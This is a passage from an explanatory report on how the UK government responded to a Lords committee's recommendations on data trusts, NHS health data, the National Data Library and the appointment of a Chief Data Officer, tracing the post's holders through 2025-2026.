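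The connection between NHS data and data trusts then largely disappeared. The Liaison Committee did not mention the NHS in its three conclusions on public understanding and data. Solloway discussed health data at length in her letter but did not mention data trusts there. She relied on data protection law, the duty of confidentiality, a national opt-out and public registers of what NHS bodies had shared. Principles published in July 2019 required commercial partnerships to aim explicitly to benefit patients and the NHS, and to give the NHS a fair return.

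One of her safeguards, an independent group, does resemble a trustee. It scrutinises every application under a 2006 law to use confidential patient information without consent. But the group only advises, and it reviews only requests to set confidentiality aside.

medConfidential, which campaigns for confidentiality and consent in health data, thought that data trusts would make matters worse. In medConfidential's *Response to the House of Lords AI Select Committee Report*, issued on the day of the 2018 report, it predicted that data trusts for public datasets, such as tax records, would cause "fundamental distrust in AI". It argued that the NHS had shown how the model ends badly when the main motives are commercial. The group didn't name a case, though care.data, a plan to pool GP records that NHS England abandoned in 2016, would fit.

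According to Tech Monitor, a Commons committee proposed data trusts in 2018 as a forum for negotiating over public data, including the NHS's, because partnerships were already going ahead without comprehensive national guidance. Trustees with a duty to patients could have asked why DeepMind needed so many records, and refused access. Future Care Capital, a charity, also hoped that data trusts could restore confidence by showing patients who held their data and why.

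medConfidential is more convincing than its critics about the 2018 proposal, but less convincing about data trusts in general.

According to an assessment commissioned by the Open Data Institute, the case for government support of data trusts rested on productivity and the development of AI, the motive that medConfidential distrusted. Trustees whose job is to increase data sharing won't reassure many patients. Patients might have more confidence in trustees who answer to them and sometimes refuse access, but nobody has tried this with NHS records on a large scale.

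### Health data after the pandemic

The government built new systems without waiting for data trusts. In March 2020 NHS England began assembling the COVID-19 Data Store, which combined information such as hospital capacity and test results to help plan the response. Several technology companies helped, including Palantir, an American data analysis firm. That October Natalie Banner, who led the Understanding Patient Data programme, listed the store among partnerships set up quickly in the crisis, and warned that such arrangements "may have a long shelf life". Palantir's involvement did continue. It won a longer contract that December, and in November 2023 NHS England chose a group led by the company to supply the Federated Data Platform, software that connects data across the health service, for up to £330 million over seven years.

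Too little sharing also did harm. The Lords Public Services Committee found that councils and charities could not get the NHS data they needed to help vulnerable people early in the pandemic. A data trust with emergency rules already agreed might have helped them, but nobody could sensibly have set one up in March 2020.

The plan for GP records came closest to directly testing the Liaison Committee's warning. In May 2021, five months after the Lords asked the government to actively explain data use, NHS Digital announced that it would start collecting data from GP records across England on 1 July, for planning and research. Patients had about six weeks to opt out, and many had not heard of the plan. More than a million people opted out that summer. Ministers delayed the start to September, and in July they dropped the date. They promised not to start until patients could delete their data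 even after it had been collected, researchers could access the data only inside a secure system, and the government had run a proper information campaign.

The plan was poorly explained, as the Lords had feared, but it also gave patients little control. NHS Digital took independent advice on who should receive data but made the decision itself. Patients who disliked the plan could only withdraw their own records. Nicola Byrne, the National Data Guardian, later told a House of Commons committee that the government's failure to mention opt-outs in its health data strategy was "a serious omission". She added that people cared about what their data was used for as well as about privacy. An opt-out is a crude way to express a view about uses, because someone happy to help cancer research but not an insurer has to accept or refuse both.

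The later programmes have not transferred the decision to trustees either. On the Federated Data Platform, each hospital trust controls the data in its own part and NHS England controls the national part. In April 2025 the government and Wellcome, a medical research charity, announced up to £600 million for a Health Data Research Service, which would give researchers a single point of access to health data. Baroness Blackwood had urged ministers a year earlier to deal with the problem of 160 trusts and 6,500 GPs, according to Parallel Parliament's *Health Data* (2024). A researcher who must satisfy even a fraction of them separately may give up, so researchers need a single place to apply. But it protects patients only if whoever considers the applications is independent and free to refuse, and the announcement did not promise a body of trustees.

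### The National Data Library

The government's other large plan, the National Data Library, covers public data well beyond health. In January 2025 ministers were still promising details "in due course", according to *AI opportunity action plan*, a summary by BCS, the professional body for computing. Peers had proposed designating certain valuable or sensitive datasets as sovereign data assets. Baroness Kidron recalled a minister suggesting that the library made this unnecessary, in Parallel Parliament's *AI and Creative Technologies (Communications and Digital Committee Report)*.

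DSIT commissioned research on public attitudes to the proposed National Data Library. For Ipsos' *National Data Library Report* (2026), researchers spoke to 79 people between 11 February and 5 March 2025. Sixty-nine joined ten two-hour online focus groups, four in England and two in each of the other nations, and ten digitally excluded people were interviewed by telephone. The researchers asked for spontaneous reactions, then explained the proposal and discussed invented scenarios, such as licensing detailed maps to technology companies. The research can show how views change as people learn more, which is close to what the Lords wanted to know about explanation, though a sample like this can't show how common a view is nationally.

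The name immediately confused participants, who took "library" to mean one big store that anybody could browse. One called it "a hacker's dream". The researchers explained that it could instead be a catalogue, with each organisation keeping its own data and agreeing terms with authorised users. This reassured many people, but Ipsos found that they often went back to imagining a central store. Many also assumed that the government already shared vast amounts of data about them. When the researchers said that it shared very little, some refused to believe them, and one asked for proof.

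Explanation therefore helped, though less than the Liaison Committee might have hoped, and helped most when it included rules. Participants wanted to know who could see which data and why. They preferred anonymised or aggregate data, access limited to public or non-profit bodies, and regular audits. Some suggested an independent regulator. They also put transparency first, but DSIT did not publish the study until 15 April 2026, more than a year after the last interview.

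The catalogue described to participants is not a data trust, because the organisation that holds the data would still agree the terms of access. A department could therefore approve the use of its own records without asking an outside trustee. Participants did not exactly ask for trustees either. The regulator they wanted would mainly check that users followed the rules. Many wanted to decide on access themselves, through a personal right to opt in or out, sometimes for each project. Ipsos noted that they gave little thought to how this would work in practice. Few people would want to consider every research proposal that involves their records, so an independent trustee would be most useful for those decisions.

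## Why did the report want a Chief Data Officer, and did government appoint one?

A data trust would look after one set of data, but the Liaison Committee also wanted someone to be responsible for how the whole of government handles data. In recommendation 79, it called for the immediate appointment of a Chief Data Officer to champion AI in the public service and embed "the safe and principled use of public data".

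Those duties could conflict. An official whose job is to show departments what AI can do will want projects to go ahead, but would sometimes have to tell a department not to use people's records. The committee presumably combined the duties because it thought the public would not accept AI in public services without safeguards.

The request for a Chief Data Officer was part of a wider complaint about coordination. In the recommendations that DCMS reprinted, the committee praised the government for setting up advisory bodies but wanted "more and better coordination", starting at the top. It asked for a Cabinet committee, a standing group of senior ministers, to direct AI policy and the use of data and technology by national and local government. This group would first commission a five-year AI strategy. UKAuthority's *Lords call for increased effort on ethical AI* described the Chief Data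 Officer as a crucial step towards better coordination. A Chief Data Officer can write a common standard for departments, but it may take ministers to overrule a department that refuses to follow it.

Solloway, the science minister, had given the House of Lords Liaison Committee some evidence for this complaint in October 2020. She said she had asked for a grid of who did what because she "was not quite sure where everything sat". The grid listed AI policy under a joint unit of two departments, and listed both the use of AI in government and the government's use of data under the Government Digital Service (GDS) and the Cabinet Office.

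### The post before 2020

Mike Bracken, the head of GDS, had already held the title of Chief Data Officer for a few months from March 2015, alongside his existing job. Bracken (2015) explained in *Data as a public asset* that the government had consulted more than 50 of its own parts, and nearly all wanted someone at the centre to bring people together and set standards. He planned to set those standards, open up government data and get officials to use data in their decisions.

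By September he had left government and given up the role. Paul Maltby took over the data work at the Government Digital Service (GDS), but its *What’s happening with data* (2015) announced no new Chief Data Officer. It said that GDS was not building "a data empire" and that departments would keep managing their own data.

In 2017 the government committed to appointing a Chief Data Officer, and it later gave 2020 as the date. The National Audit Office, which examines public spending for Parliament, criticised the delay in 2019. According to Computer Weekly's *Government must address shortcomings to make data strategy work*, it found that government had lacked "clear and sustained strategic leadership on data", and that departments had therefore given too little priority to improving their data. The auditors counted more than 20 ways of identifying people and businesses across ten departments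 and agencies, with no single standard for recording names, addresses or dates of birth.

John Manzoni, then chief executive of the civil service, explained the delay to the Public Accounts Committee that year. Computer Weekly's *Conditions ‘not quite there’ for government chief data officer* reports that he agreed government needed a Chief Data Officer and said nine departments had their own. But until recently he had felt that the conditions for success were "not quite there". He expected to hire an outsider and did not want such a senior appointment to fail. Sarah Healey, the top official at DCMS, added that she and Manzoni had not yet decided which department the officer should sit in.

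Manzoni's caution is understandable after Bracken's short tenure, but his reasoning was rather circular. He was waiting for departments to value data before appointing a leader, while the auditors thought departments neglected data for lack of one. Brexit caused further delay when DCMS moved ten staff off the National Data Strategy and paused that work for four months.

The National Data Strategy, published in September 2020, renewed the promise to appoint a Chief Data Officer (Bushell-Embling, 2020, *UK announces National Data Strategy*). The officer would lead work in five areas, including ethics and public trust, according to Global Government Forum's *UK data strategy signals new cross-government standards*. So in December the Lords were largely asking ministers to speed up an appointment they had already promised, and the committee's main addition was the duty to champion AI.

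### Dinenage's case for shared responsibility

Nobody on the government side argued against a Chief Data Officer at the October hearing. Baroness Rock asked about a different post, a dedicated minister for AI, and Caroline Dinenage, the digital minister, opposed it. Dinenage told the House of Lords Liaison Committee that if one person in one department is responsible for everything, other departments "may slightly disengage". She thought everybody needed to take responsibility for AI because it affected every part of government.

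Her example came from her time as a health minister. Officials first wrote a strategy for carers purely from the health department's point of view, so it left out children who are carers and carers who depend on benefits. She brought in other departments, and seven ministers eventually signed it. Lord Clement-Jones called hers the most sophisticated argument against a single AI minister he had yet heard, and she replied that it came from "bitter experience".

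A minister for AI might take decisions away from colleagues, who could then treat AI as somebody else's responsibility. This argument is much weaker against a Chief Data Officer, because an official at the centre of government can't take over the tax authority's records, and the head of each department remains accountable for its data. Departments are more likely to ignore a Chief Data Officer than to rely on one for everything.

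Some of the work also needs a single decision. If ten departments each feel responsible for recording addresses properly, they may well end up with ten good systems that don't match. Dinenage has a point about decisions such as whether a jobcentre should use a particular record to look for fraud, because the people who run the service know most about what could go wrong. But even her carers strategy needed someone to notice the gap and bring in the other departments.

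Later evidence on data protection also counts against relying on shared ownership alone. Aimee Smith, who became Government Chief Data Officer in late 2025, told the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee (*Oral evidence*, 2026) that government had previously depended on a volunteer network of data protection and information security officers to put together a central picture. She said they were experienced and knowledgeable, but not always the most senior people on data in their departments.

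### Three appointments and no Chief Data Officer

In its February 2021 reply, DCMS defended "shared responsibility" for AI across government and did not agree to a Cabinet committee. It said a national AI strategy, which ministers were still considering, would cover governance, including at Cabinet committee level.

DCMS neither accepted nor rejected recommendation 79. It named three new leaders, none of them a Chief Data Officer: Paul Willmott would chair a new Central Digital and Data Office (CDDO) in the Cabinet Office, Joanna Davinson would run it, and Tom Read would be chief executive of GDS. DCMS said their review would consider who should be accountable for data.

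The appointments came out of a search for a different official, a Government Chief Digital Officer, who would lead all of the government's digital, data and technology work. Recruitment began in August 2020. Willmott was the favourite but wanted to keep his job at Lego. Alex Chisholm, the civil service's chief operating officer, explained in Government Digital Service's *New year, new DDaT leadership* (2021) that he had therefore created the CDDO, with Willmott as chair, to do what he had expected of the digital officer. Insiders told Tech Monitor that this was "shuffling things around" and made it harder to see who was responsible.

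Chisholm's list of the CDDO's tasks included advising ministers, reviewing departments' progress every quarter and reforming how government buys technology. Neither AI nor the safe use of personal data was on the list, so the new office was a poor answer to the Lords, though it may well have been a sensible reform.

The government returned to the idea within months. Tech Monitor reported that Willmott invited applications for Chief Data Officer at a public event in May 2021. Davinson said the officer's job would be "not to do it all but to convene and lead" people working on data across departments. This role was a reasonable compromise between the positions of the Lords and Dinenage. Davinson said the CDDO preferred persuasion but could also block departments' spending on technology.

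By February 2022 the CDDO had a Chief Data Officer, according to the government's *Organising for digital delivery (progress update, February 2022)* (2022). The officer, whom the update did not name, had set up a council of departmental Chief Data Officers. The CDDO had also created a Digital and Data Board for permanent secretaries, the officials who head departments. The board was the nearest thing to the Cabinet committee the Lords had wanted, but it consisted of officials, and its job was to make central government more digital. The Lords had also wanted their committee to cover local government, which had no obvious place in the board's work.

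### The debate of May 2022

Co-ordination was one of Clement-Jones's five main themes in the Lords debate of 25 May 2022. He praised the aims of the National AI Strategy, published in September 2021, but noted that ministers had not agreed to a Cabinet committee. He said that government now had ethical guidance for automated decisions but no way to make central or local government comply with it, and that the Home Office seemed to be "still a law unto itself". According to Hansard, he still wanted a mechanism for co-ordination and compliance "at the highest level".

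The Bishop of Oxford agreed that no robust co-ordinating body yet existed. Baroness Merron, for Labour, wanted the plan to come from the heart of government and hoped to hear how well the strategy had brought departments together. Lord Parkinson, the minister, set out the strategy's objectives and promised an update in a forthcoming action plan. He didn't give the assessment Merron wanted or return to the question of a Cabinet committee. Clement-Jones thanked him and said peers always want "stronger meat".

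Nobody in the debate mentioned the Chief Data Officer, although one had been in post since at least February. The peers who had asked for the post may not have known it was filled, or may not have thought it important enough to count as co-ordination.

### Who has held the post since

Sue Bateman was the CDDO's Chief Data Officer by May 2023, according to the Data Architecture blog's *Invitation to present at DataConnect23* (2023). In a February interview with the Civil Service (2024), she was interim Chief Data Officer. She said that departments often complained of not knowing what data the rest of government held, and that her team was building a "data marketplace" where they could find out. As an example of good data use, she described powers that let government and energy suppliers share data and offer help directly to people in fuel poverty, who previously had to apply. She also recommended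 caution with generative AI.

Craig Suckling took over as Chief Data Officer in March 2024, joining from Amazon Web Services, as CDO Magazine's *UK Government Appoints Craig Suckling as Chief Data Officer* (2024) announced. He left early in 2025 for the technology firm Capgemini. Lindsay Mason, from the Ministry of Defence, filled in from June while the government advertised the permanent job at up to £175,000, according to Computer Weekly's *Government hires chief data officer* (2025). By then the CDDO, which ministers had offered the Lords in place of a Chief Data Officer, had lasted about four years before the government merged it back into GDS.

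Aimee Smith, the permanent replacement, had spent 25 years with the Metropolitan Police, most recently as its director of data. She had started by 11 December 2025, when *New government chief data officer appointed* (Trendall, 2025) reported her arrival. She was the fourth person to hold the post in less than three years. Getting departments to adopt common standards takes much longer than any of her recent predecessors seem to have had, and each new officer has to win over the departments again.

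### The job the Lords described and the job that exists

The government's profile page, *Aimee Smith*, lists the post's duties as fostering a "data-centric culture" across government and the wider public sector, leading a government-wide data strategy, promoting common standards and improving data sharing. This is close to what Bracken set out to do in 2015, which suggests that his successors had been able to finish little of it. The Lords had wanted someone to champion AI and guard public data, but the published duties mention neither AI nor safety.

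The safety part changed in 2026. On 10 February Smith gave evidence to the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, which was investigating data security after a Ministry of Defence official leaked a spreadsheet with 18,000 lines of information about Afghans and others who had worked with the UK. Dame Chi Onwurah, who chaired the session, pointed out that the description of Smith's role left out data security. Smith said it was now an explicit part of her job, and that she was the single point of accountability for co-ordinating data protection, compliance and risk across government. She was also building a central team to prevent data losses, something she did not think government had invested in before.

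The leak happened in February 2022, when the government already had a Chief Data Officer. An official in another department caused it by mistake, so it would be unfair to blame the Chief Data Officer, but the timing shows that the appointment alone could do little. A government review made 14 recommendations on information security, all due by January 2024. When MPs asked in 2026 how many the government had completed, Ian Murray, the minister for digital government, said "thirteen and a half", if not all 14.

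Smith's powers are still limited. She can publish principles, help departments set up their software and report on them to their permanent secretaries. She couldn't simply stop staff from emailing files, because attachments may be the only way to move information between old systems in some departments. Sponsoring departments remain responsible for the many public bodies outside the main departments.

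Murray told the MPs that 90% of departments fully complied with the government's data protection and security principles. The figure relies on departments' own answers and gives each department equal weight, so, as the Conservative MP Kit Malthouse objected, the largest department could be failing without changing it much. Vincent Devine, the government's chief security officer, conceded that compliance was necessary for security but did not guarantee it.

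Even if Smith succeeds, she will have made the use of data "safe" but not necessarily "principled", as the Lords also wanted. A department can keep its records secure and still use them in a way people find unfair, as Ofqual did with the exam grades. Under government guidance on preparing datasets for AI, departments are expected to document the legal basis and the ethical considerations, according to Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence*. The department that wants to use the data therefore makes the first judgment, and nothing in Smith's published duties gives her the power to overrule it.

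Other people have largely taken on the job of promoting AI. The Incubator for AI, a government team that builds AI tools, joined GDS in 2025, so Smith has colleagues who promote AI full time. That may be better than the Lords' design, since she doesn't have to promote projects whose data she may need to question. But the tools still depend on her work on data. In March 2025, ten years after Bracken's appointment, the Public Accounts Committee warned that poor-quality data and out-of-date technology threatened the government's plans for AI. MLex's *UK government's use of AI is threatened by poor-quality data* (2025) reports that the committee wanted a senior digital officer in every department. This would give departments more of the ownership that Dinenage had argued for and give a Chief Data Officer senior people to work with.
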